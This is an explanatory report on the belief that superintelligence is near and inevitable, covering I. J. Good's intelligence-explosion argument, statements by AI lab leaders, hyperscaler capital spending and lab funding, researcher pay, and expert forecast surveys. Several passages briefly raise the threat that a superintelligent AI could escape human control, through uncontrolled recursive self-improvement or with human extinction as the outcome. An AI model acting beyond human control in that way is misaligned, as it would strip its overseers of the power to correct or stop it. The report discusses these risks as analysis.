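# Rising investment in frontier AI and the belief that superintelligence is near and inevitable

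## What do people mean when they say superintelligence is near and inevitable?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it. For decades, it was discussed mostly by mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers. Now several of the world's largest technology companies say they are trying to build it, and some of their leaders expect it within a few years. Some people in and around the industry speak as if nothing could stop it.

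Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a step below superintelligence and means AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. The term has no agreed definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a test based on jobs. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". Lockwood, who keeps a dated list of such predictions, records Amodei explaining in 2026 that this means AI able to do most or all jobs. By 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, considered AGI "not a super-useful term". Because definitions differ, two people who fully agree about the technology can still give different dates for AGI.

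People in the field call those dates timelines. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, usually given as a median year, by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached that level. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the standard examples, and Meta has spent heavily to join them.

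### From a 1965 paper to a company goal

The argument behind most talk of superintelligence comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) considered a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than its makers could. The better machine could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement, and in practice they mean AI doing the research that produces better AI.

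The argument covers what follows once somebody has built the first such machine, but not when that will happen. Good thought the machine would probably exist before the year 2000, which turned out to be wrong. He also expected that its designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. The labs have mostly trained ever larger networks on ever more data instead.

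Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted that passage in *Superintelligence* (2014) and made the condition his main subject, asking how anyone would control a machine much cleverer than its makers and what would happen if they failed. Altman praised the book in 2015, some months before he helped to found OpenAI, so the theory of the danger and the plan to build such a machine developed among people who read each other's work.

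OpenAI's 2018 charter referred only to AGI, not superintelligence. It warned that a race in the late stages of AGI development could leave no time for safety precautions, and promised that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the pursuit of AGI went from a research ambition to a mass-market business with rivals.

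Soon after, some AI leaders began to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist until the month before, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that promised to build safe superintelligence as its only product. That September, Altman suggested that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that in June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, at the centre of its AI effort. Wang now runs a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

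*Narrative power in the AI era*, by the venture firm Foundation Capital, argues that companies switched to the word "superintelligence" because human-level performance had begun to feel like an outdated goal and they needed a new one. It adds that a superintelligence lab helps to justify enormous spending and attracts top researchers better than a project to improve advertising would. This is a fair point about the companies' motives, but it leaves open whether they are also right about the technology.

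### Where AI stands in December 2026

The case for taking this claim seriously rests on what AI systems can now do. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that others have since independently verified the proof. A month earlier, *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) listed the Navier–Stokes problem, which like the Riemann hypothesis carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize, among the questions that AI had helped to answer. Clark also reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions across many subjects, rose from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7% in October 2026. Since 2024, the length of software task that a leading system completes half the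 time, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, has doubled every three to four months.

### Four claims that people run together

None of this settles what someone means by saying that superintelligence is near and inevitable. There are at least four claims in play:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. It is near: it will arrive within years if development continues. (The nearness claim.)
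3. Someone will build it whatever others decide. (The inevitability claim.)
4. It should be built.

They tend to travel as a package, but people hold each of them without the next.

Some people think superintelligence is possible but not near. The philosopher Dan Williams describes one such position, which he calls responsible AI scepticism and is broadly sympathetic to. People who hold it accept that AI systems are improving fast, and they don't think the human mind has a mysterious ingredient that machines could never copy. But compared with enthusiasts, they expect AI to speed up AI research more slowly, superintelligence to be patchier and less powerful, and the effects on ordinary life to take longer. One of their reasons is that predictions of the largest and fastest change in human history should meet a high standard of evidence. Williams grants that he knows of no conclusive sceptical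 argument, and that enthusiasts have lately had the better forecasting record. In a 2022 tournament, a group of forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and an AI system reached it in July 2025.

Among people who worry about the technology, the more common view is, if anything, that superintelligence is near but not inevitable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, is an example. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) define superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades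 away. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, but they think governments can prevent it with a sufficiently aggressive policy response.

About 1,337 lab employees, including chief scientists and co-founders, took a milder version of the same position in a 2026 statement, which Clark reprinted in full in *Import AI 467*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier".

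Their statement also shows that the word "inevitable" is ambiguous. The signatories complained that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If that is right, one lab's decision to stop would change little, but a joint decision might still change a lot, and the signatories plainly believe that it could. A good deal of argument about AI confuses "nobody can stop this alone" with "nobody can stop this". In a third sense of the word, superintelligence is bound to come eventually, but people can still choose whether that takes three years or thirty.

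Someone can also believe that AI's advance is hard to stop and wish it weren't happening. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies present systems, told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he partly regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. He was speaking of his past research, not superintelligence, but he was likewise describing progress as hard to stop without recommending that anyone pursue it.

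People can also want superintelligence built without believing that it is near or inevitable. "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine," I. J. Good wrote, in the opening line of organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He was urging people to build the machine, which would have been pointless if it were coming anyway.

### What the builders say

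With the claims apart, the recent statements of the people building these systems turn out to be less uniform than they sound.

Altman's June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", makes the strongest claim of nearness by putting the start in the past: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The image also suggests inevitability, because nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can return. Altman, whose company is in the business of building superintelligence, plainly also thinks that it should be built.

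Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, borrowed the same image for the title of a lecture, "Inside the Event Horizon", which he gave to economists and central bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. He told them "The singularity is here," using the word to mean a period when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep pace. He asked them to imagine the world's roughly ten million scientists directing a billion virtual ones, and said that humanity had "a handful of years" to grow wiser.

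These claims are about nearness, but Clark spent the end of the lecture on choices: which research to leave to machines, how much of their work people need to understand, and what rules the companies should face. He said the world would have to go slowly and deliberately, and "pace or otherwise control" the technology's development. He wants it built for its benefits to medicine, energy and food, and he denies that its course is fixed, but he did not say that humanity might decide against building it. According to NDTV, he had favoured slowing down in an Oxford lecture that May, while citing international competition as a barrier. That puts him near the "nobody can stop this alone" reading.

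Amodei comes closest to explicitly claiming that superintelligence is inevitable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that humanity is entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". Yet he also signed the employees' statement asking for ways to slow frontier AI development. These positions are consistent only if he means that the passage is certain to happen but at an uncertain pace.

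Wang published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving" on X on 22 November 2026, just after news of the Riemann proof. He wrote that the models are clearly going to be "intelligent enough to automate ...", and that the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" rather than intelligence. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement. In a passage that Giella (2026) quotes in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, he expressed the same doubt about controlling a system a thousand times smarter than humans in every field.

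Readers took this as an announcement of doom from someone responsible for bringing it about. But in the same essay, Wang criticized "a particular form of lazy thinking" in the industry, the view that superintelligence is inevitable and that making it safe is the only problem left. After the uproar he said more bluntly, "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable." Lichtenberg reports that he cited as evidence Meta's decision to hold back its Muse model for months and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's call for labs to devote most of their computing power to customers instead of to AI that improves itself. Both are choices about how to continue building AI. Wang rejects a "handover" of society to AI, but he has not said that Meta should stop building it.

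People disagree about whether anyone can build superintelligence without handing the future to machines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, a weekly commentary on AI, also opposes handing it over, but argues that once superintelligence exists, the known alternatives all look even worse in some way. If nobody has a good plan for even a well-behaved superintelligence, he writes, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one. He shares much of Wang's worry but draws the opposite conclusion about what to do now.

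In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published in August 2026, Zuckerberg writes that people will be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years" to start businesses, make discoveries and improve their health. He says the question that matters is who gets access, and that everyone should. He also finds it "surprising" that AI developers talk so much of doom. He and his own chief AI officer differ partly because "superintelligence" can mean either a tool that helps someone run a company or a mind a thousand times more capable than any human, and these are different forecasts.

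All these men have a financial or reputational stake, or both, in whether superintelligence is near and inevitable, and critics have noticed. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) treats the inevitability claim as a political story in which technology leaders present godlike AI as certain and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. This criticism fits some of the rhetoric, but it fits Wang's essay poorly because he told his own industry that the certainty was an excuse.

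How much of the new confidence comes from evidence about AI, and how much from the money now being invested in it? If one company or country held back, would another build superintelligence anyway, and could they hold back together? How has the belief that nobody can stop superintelligence already affected work on AI safety and attempts to slow its development?

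## How much money and talent now go into building it?

No company publishes how much it spends on superintelligence. The nearest public measure is capital expenditure, or capex, a company's spending on long-lived assets. For the largest technology companies, that now means mostly data centres and the chips in them. A handful of firms, known in the industry as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres, do most of this spending. They use some of the computing capacity themselves and rent the rest to others as cloud services.

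### Capital spending since 2020

The yearly figures below come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart that combines past spending with analysts' consensus forecasts.

| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | |
| 2021 | 131 | +35% |
| 2022 | 159 | +21% |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% |
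| 2026 | 777 (forecast) | +87% |
| 2027 | about 1,100 (forecast) | |
| 2028 | about 1,200 (forecast) | |
| 2029 | about 1,100 (forecast) | |
| 2030 | about 1,200 (forecast) | |

Vanguard labels the 2026 figure as actual spending, which it can't be while the year is unfinished, and doesn't name the companies. Other counts name them. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times tally cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). The research group Epoch AI added Oracle and got nearly $500 billion for the same year. Accounting explains part of the gap. Companies differ on whether capex includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* uses company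 filings to count the leases for all of them.

Spending rose sharply after 2023, whichever companies one counts. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If that trend continued, Epoch AI's five companies would spend $770 billion in 2026, which was more than the companies or the analysts who follow them expected when the figure was published. Their forecasts have since risen to match the trend. In January the four largest companies planned to spend at least $640 billion this year. By October they planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of company results.

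Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon reported $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. The Amazon and Microsoft figures include finance leases. In cash, Amazon spent $75.9 billion, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), and Microsoft spent $39.4 billion, which would bring the total down to about $202 billion. That is still more than the four companies spent in any year before 2024.

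The full-year guidance breaks down into $220 billion from Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion from Alphabet, $135 billion to $145 billion from Meta and $170 billion from Microsoft. Only Microsoft has lowered its plans lately, from $190 billion in the spring. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed the latest cut to delays in capacity due from other companies. She also said that demand still exceeded supply, so the cut does not suggest that Microsoft wants to invest less.

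Amazon has promised to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet has promised a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' spending will probably reach a trillion dollars that year. The analysts in Vanguard's series expect roughly the same level, but think spending will stay there until 2030 instead of continuing to grow by 70% a year. Such forecasts badly underestimated spending in 2026, so the predicted plateau may reflect analysts' caution more than the companies' plans.

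### Three trillion dollars of promises

Besides their capex to date, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have signed contracts for future years worth more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg tally. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about $1.3 trillion is for leases that haven't started and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. A similar tally in July, covering four of the five companies, came to about $2.4 trillion. Alphabet's commitments have grown nearly eightfold in a year.

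Most of this total can be checked against the companies' quarterly filings. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) covers the filings of three of them. Alphabet reported $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases not yet begun, or about $1.05 trillion altogether. The same two categories add up to $810 billion for Meta and $419 billion for Amazon, whose figure includes contracts for equipment, energy, software and digital content. The three companies' commitments come to almost $2.3 trillion, which leaves some $900 billion for Microsoft and Oracle. That remainder is harder to verify because Microsoft's filing gives no total for purchase commitments.

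But the sum is rough because the companies use different rules. Where a price or volume can vary, Alphabet counts the most it could have to pay, while Meta and Amazon count the least. Alphabet includes open purchase orders, but Amazon leaves out ordinary orders it can generally cancel. The same computing capacity can also be counted twice, because Meta's total includes cloud services it will rent from other companies, and those companies may have ordered chips and leased buildings to supply them.

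The spending commitments also extend beyond the next year or two. Alphabet must pay $213 billion of its commitments within 12 months, but some of its energy contracts run until 2054. Meta must pay about $167 billion by the end of 2027 and the remaining $287 billion later, not counting leases that can last 30 years. A company generally pays only if the supplier delivers.

The contracts make it expensive to change course. Many energy agreements require Alphabet to pay for a minimum amount of power whether or not it uses it, with large fees for ending them early. However, the companies have promised to pay for computing capacity, and their leases don't require them to use it to train more powerful models. A company that decided against training one could still sell the capacity to customers of existing models.

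### What the totals count

Much of this spending also serves ordinary business purposes. Amazon's $220 billion covers robots and satellites as well as chips (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Of the $78.7 billion it spent last quarter, about $51 billion went to its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, which rents computers to retailers, banks and governments for everyday uses. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that customers who spend on AI also buy more of the division's ordinary computing.

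Many AI chips run finished models instead of training new ones. This is called inference, and it happens whenever a chatbot answers a question or a coding agent takes a step. Investment is shifting from training towards inference as models grow more complex, according to the market research firm Dell'Oro, whose figures appear in Lightwave's *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated*. Dell'Oro counts only data centres, and its 2025 total for the four largest American cloud providers was a little over $340 billion. This suggests that roughly a sixth of the $410 billion of total capex was spent on things other than data centres.

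Higher prices account for another part of the growth. When Microsoft was still planning to spend $190 billion in 2026, Hood attributed $25 billion of it, about 13%, to higher prices for memory chips and other components. Meta cited component prices as one reason for raising its forecast. The extra spending buys no additional computing power, so growth in capex overstates growth in the number of machines.

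The assets also have very different useful lives. Around 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure last quarter went on servers and networking gear, which it expects to use for about six years. The rest went on data centres, which have lives of seven to 40 years. About three quarters of Microsoft's capital spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If a company stopped buying chips, the ones it had would be largely obsolete within a decade, but its buildings and power connections would still be useful.

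Fitzgerald's tally also counts, as a running joke, how often each company's executives said "superintelligence" when explaining their results. Amazon's and Google's never did. Jassy justified the spending by predicting that Amazon's cloud sales would grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. Zuckerberg, by contrast, opened Meta's results by announcing progress towards "personal superintelligence for everyone". Much of the $740 billion is therefore a bet that businesses will keep buying more of what they already buy, rather than a bet on superintelligence.

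### How much reaches research at the frontier labs

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computers, so much of the computing power they use is counted in other companies' capital spending. Epoch AI found that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, by an Epoch AI researcher, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI computing power operating worldwide at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference together. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI and the other leading developers combined probably used less than half.

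The labs divide their computing power between developing models and serving customers. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between the two in 2025. By Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training that year and about $2.7 billion on inference, so about 60% of its spending on computing went to development.

Research and training at all the frontier labs together took roughly 5% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's research and training alone took about 5% to 7%. The upper limit holds if the labs together used less than half of the world's AI computing power and devoted 50% to 60% of their share to development. The range is wide because Google and Meta don't report what their own labs use.

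The share looks smaller in dollars. OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, up from about $5 billion the year before. Adding Anthropic's $4.1 billion gives around $13 billion, or 3% of the four largest companies' capex that year. But this comparison understates the labs' share, because they pay year by year to rent machines that other companies bought all at once, and because it leaves out every lab those companies own.

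AI labs spend most of their research money on experiments to find out which ideas work and on models they never release. At OpenAI and the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai, the final training runs for released models used a small share of all computing for research and development.

The labs' share is growing. OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that Anthropic's spending on computing was increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the largest cloud companies' capital spending was not quite doubling.

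### The labs' funding and revenue

The independent labs can't pay for all this from sales, so they raise money from investors. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a $40 billion round, led by the Japanese group SoftBank, that valued the company at $300 billion. A year later it closed a $122 billion round at a valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion in September 2025, and $30 billion at $380 billion in February 2026. A valuation is the price of the newest shares times the total number of shares, so it reflects the latest investors' hopes, not the money the company has.

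Some labs are turning to the stock market. MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document a company must submit to the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, and amended it in November. A listing would give Anthropic access to many more investors and require it to publish audited accounts. Outsiders have so far had to rely on leaks and estimates of its finances.

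OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently, so their reported figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, was approaching $50 billion at the end of September 2026. A figure of about $70 billion that had circulated a few weeks earlier was an adjusted one. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies in its revenue and OpenAI doesn't, so investors had scaled up OpenAI's figure to compare the two, according to a Financial Times report that appears in *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

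Running the models uses up much of that revenue. Epoch AI estimates that between August and December 2025, OpenAI took in $6 billion and spent $4 billion on inference, before paying for staff, marketing or developing the next model. In its own optimistic projection at the time, Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025. Investors who accept such losses are betting that revenue will keep growing several-fold. They don't need to believe in superintelligence to make that bet, although believing in it would make the bet easier to accept.

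### Where the money comes from

Until recently the hyperscalers paid for their data centres out of profits from advertising, software and cloud services. As a group, they no longer can. Ehsan (2026) calculated in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, while their operations brought in $542.9 billion. That had never happened before in records going back to 2011. A year earlier the five had $143.5 billion left over.

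Amazon (2026) reported that its free cash flow, the cash left after capex, was minus $42.4 billion over twelve months, down from $14.8 billion the year before. The company attributed the fall mainly to investment in AI. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, though a build-up of inventory and a European fine lowered that figure. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion in the same three months.

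The five companies first cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion, and then began to borrow and sell new shares. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from shares in a single quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Microsoft sold $25 billion of dollar bonds in October, its first since 2017. Meta was selling $35 billion of stock the same month as part of a $60 billion plan (Second Order by TKN, 2026, *Hyperscalers Stack*).

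Leasing spreads the cost further and keeps some of it off the balance sheet for a while. Meta owns and will fund only 20% of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which together should cost $41 billion. Its partners will raise the rest, and Meta will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Until a lease begins, it appears only in a footnote. Meta has $356 billion of leases that have not yet begun.

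Critics worry most about deals in which suppliers invest in their own customers. A chip maker or cloud company buys shares in an AI lab, which uses the money to buy chips or rent computers, often from the same company. The supplier then reports higher sales, as well as a gain on its shares if the lab's valuation rises. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon, which supplies computing to Anthropic, booked a $9.5 billion gain on its Anthropic investments. In OpenAI's 2026 funding round, Amazon pledged $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion, and OpenAI is a large customer of both.

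These deals tie together companies that would otherwise fail separately. A disappointing year at one lab would cut its suppliers' sales and the value of their shares in the lab at the same time, just when they had to pay for data centres ordered on its behalf. But suppliers have long lent money to promising customers, and a supplier that knows the business well may be a sensible investor in it. If the labs' sales to outsiders keep growing, the deals do little harm.

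Some of those suppliers are small. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the ratio of the labs' largest contracts to the suppliers' yearly revenue, and found it was 9.9 for Oracle and 3,133 for Nscale, a young data centre company. When the lower figure for OpenAI's revenue came out on 8 October, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell by 8% and Oracle's fell by 6%. Cape Fear Advisors notes only that the falls followed the release of the figure, which was part of a dispute over definitions.

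In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks to the global financial system. Its Financial Stability Report described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it more likely that trouble in one place will spread. According to Reuters, the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank also thought share prices still looked stretched on some measures and depended on AI delivering the profits that investors expect, though it did not predict that those profits would fall short.

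Investors seem willing to fund the build-out so long as the rest of the business does well. Chittum (2026) recounts in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that after the October results, Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day, wiping out $500 billion of market value, while Amazon's fell by about 7% and Microsoft's rose by about 4%. Microsoft had just spent less than forecast, but spending may not be the only explanation, because Alphabet had also reported unexpectedly slow growth in its search business and Amazon had missed forecasts for sales and profit. Meta's shares rose by as much as 7% after its results even though it had raised the bottom of its spending range.

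They may also be looking at profits, which make the spending appear cheap. Accountants spread the cost of a server over its useful life, starting only when it is ready for use. Alphabet spent $132 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 but deducted only $22 billion of depreciation from its profits. At the end of September, it had $145 billion of assets that weren't yet in service. Those costs will reduce profits in later years, whether or not the expected revenue has arrived by then.

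### Researchers and their price

AI companies spend far less on people than on machines, but their spending on people has attracted at least as much attention. After buying its stake in Scale AI in June 2025, Meta set out to recruit researchers from its rivals for its new superintelligence laboratory. Zuckerberg approached many of them personally.

The most famous figure from that summer, a $100 million signing bonus, is also one of the least reliable. Altman said on a podcast in June that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of that size, and larger sums in yearly pay. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was being dishonest. He said that only a few people hired for senior roles could get such sums, and that they were not signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta with two other researchers, wrote that the claim that the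 three had been given $100 million bonuses was "fake news". The story made Meta look desperate, which gave Altman a reason to exaggerate, while Bosworth was speaking to colleagues who hadn't received such offers and so had a reason to play them down.

A few individual offers are better documented. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years, then accepted roughly $250 million after meeting Zuckerberg. Bloomberg reported a package of more than $200 million for Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's AI models team. The details in both reports came from unnamed people, and such packages consist largely of shares that recruits receive only if they stay or meet targets. The Wall Street Journal reported the largest figure, up to $1.5 billion over six years for Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab.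 Meta called the Journal's description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch declined at the time, then joined Meta that October on terms that neither side has published.

These sums look less strange next to capital spending. Meta now spends about $380 million a day on capital projects, so Deitke's whole four-year package equals about 16 hours of that spending. If one researcher can make a data centre even slightly more productive, the salary is cheap. That reasoning applies only to the few people who decide how a lab uses its largest experiments, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that superintelligence is close.

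High pay hasn't always been enough to keep staff. Within weeks of Meta's hiring drive, Wired reported that at least three people had left the new laboratory, two of them to return to OpenAI. Earlier in 2025, SignalFire, a venture firm that tracks careers, had found that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff and Meta 64%. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Meta's rivals have still had to pay more. A Wall Street Journal analysis found that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, far more than other technology start-ups had paid at a similar stage.

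Some leading researchers left to found their own companies instead. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in 2024, within months of its founding, and another $2 billion in 2025 at a reported valuation of $32 billion, without having released a product. Meta tried to buy the company, according to CNBC, and hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross, after Sutskever refused. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI with the stated goal of building superintelligence, and it raised $2 billion in October 2025 in a round led by Nvidia. David Silver, who led work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in its first round. Investors in such companies are buying little except the founders' reputations and a small chance of an enormous return, so their money comes closest of any in this market to a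 pure bet on superintelligence.

Universities can't compete with this, and they were losing researchers long before ChatGPT. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry in 2004, and almost 70% in 2020. Pay was one reason, and another was that the experiments had become too expensive for universities. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. A student who wants to work on the most capable systems now has few options outside the companies building them, and the people best able to judge those companies' forecasts increasingly work for them.

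## How have expert forecasts moved?

AI researchers and skilled forecasters have been asked for more than a decade when AI will overtake humans. Their predicted dates have become earlier, mostly since 2022, but still vary widely. In 2026 one group of forecasters expects AI to take over AI research during 2027, while a larger panel puts AGI at around 2050. Nearly all the questions are about AI that equals people in some respect, so superintelligence would arrive on the forecast date or later.

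### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts, and 170 people replied. Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050, and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later. Two of the four groups had attended conferences on AGI or on the philosophy of AI, so they had more reason than most researchers to take the idea seriously.

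AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run a much larger survey four times. It invites people who have published at leading AI conferences and keeps its questions almost identical so that answers can be compared from year to year. It also uses the term "high-level machine intelligence", but defines it far more strictly, as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks separately about "full automation of labour", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year by which researchers, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each.

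| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts found that experts' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only about a year between its 2016 and 2022 surveys. In the 2023 survey, a little over a year later, the date was 13 years earlier. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. AI Impacts also widened its pool from two publication venues to six, so the 2022 and 2023 respondents aren't quite the same population.

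By 2019, researchers already expected AI to reach many milestones in narrower abilities sooner than researchers had predicted in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports this result from a survey of 296 researchers, some of whom had also answered in 2016.

Later papers sometimes misreport these figures. For example, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives 2061 as the median answer to AI Impacts' question and adds that 10% of researchers answered 2026. The 2061 date comes from the 2016 survey, and by the 2023 survey the median had moved 14 years closer, to 2047. The 2026 date seems to be the year to which researchers gave a 10% chance, not the answer of 10% of researchers. In the 2023 survey, that year was 2027.

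The newest survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Even these respondents answered before almost everything that has changed people's minds in the past two years.

Only some of the questions were about superintelligence itself. In 2016 AI Impacts asked how likely it was that the intelligence explosion argument, which goes back to I. J. Good, was broadly correct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29% of respondents called it likely or quite likely, 21% gave it about even odds, and half thought it unlikely. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years.

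### Forecasting sites and the LEAP panel

Surveys of this size take years to run and publish, whereas forecasting sites update every day. On Metaculus, the best known of these sites, anyone can enter a forecast and revise it when news arrives. To meet the criteria of its main AGI question, a single system must, among other things, pass a long conversational test against expert judges and assemble a model car. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the whole field, puts the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s. It also describes a general shift in expert forecasts over five years, from the middle of the century towards the near term.

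The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more careful survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Over three years, it is regularly questioning AI scientists, people in industry and policy, economists, a sample of the public and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the great majority of the first forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. They also found that about half of the variation in the answers came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a panelist who names 2050 may also think 2035 quite possible.

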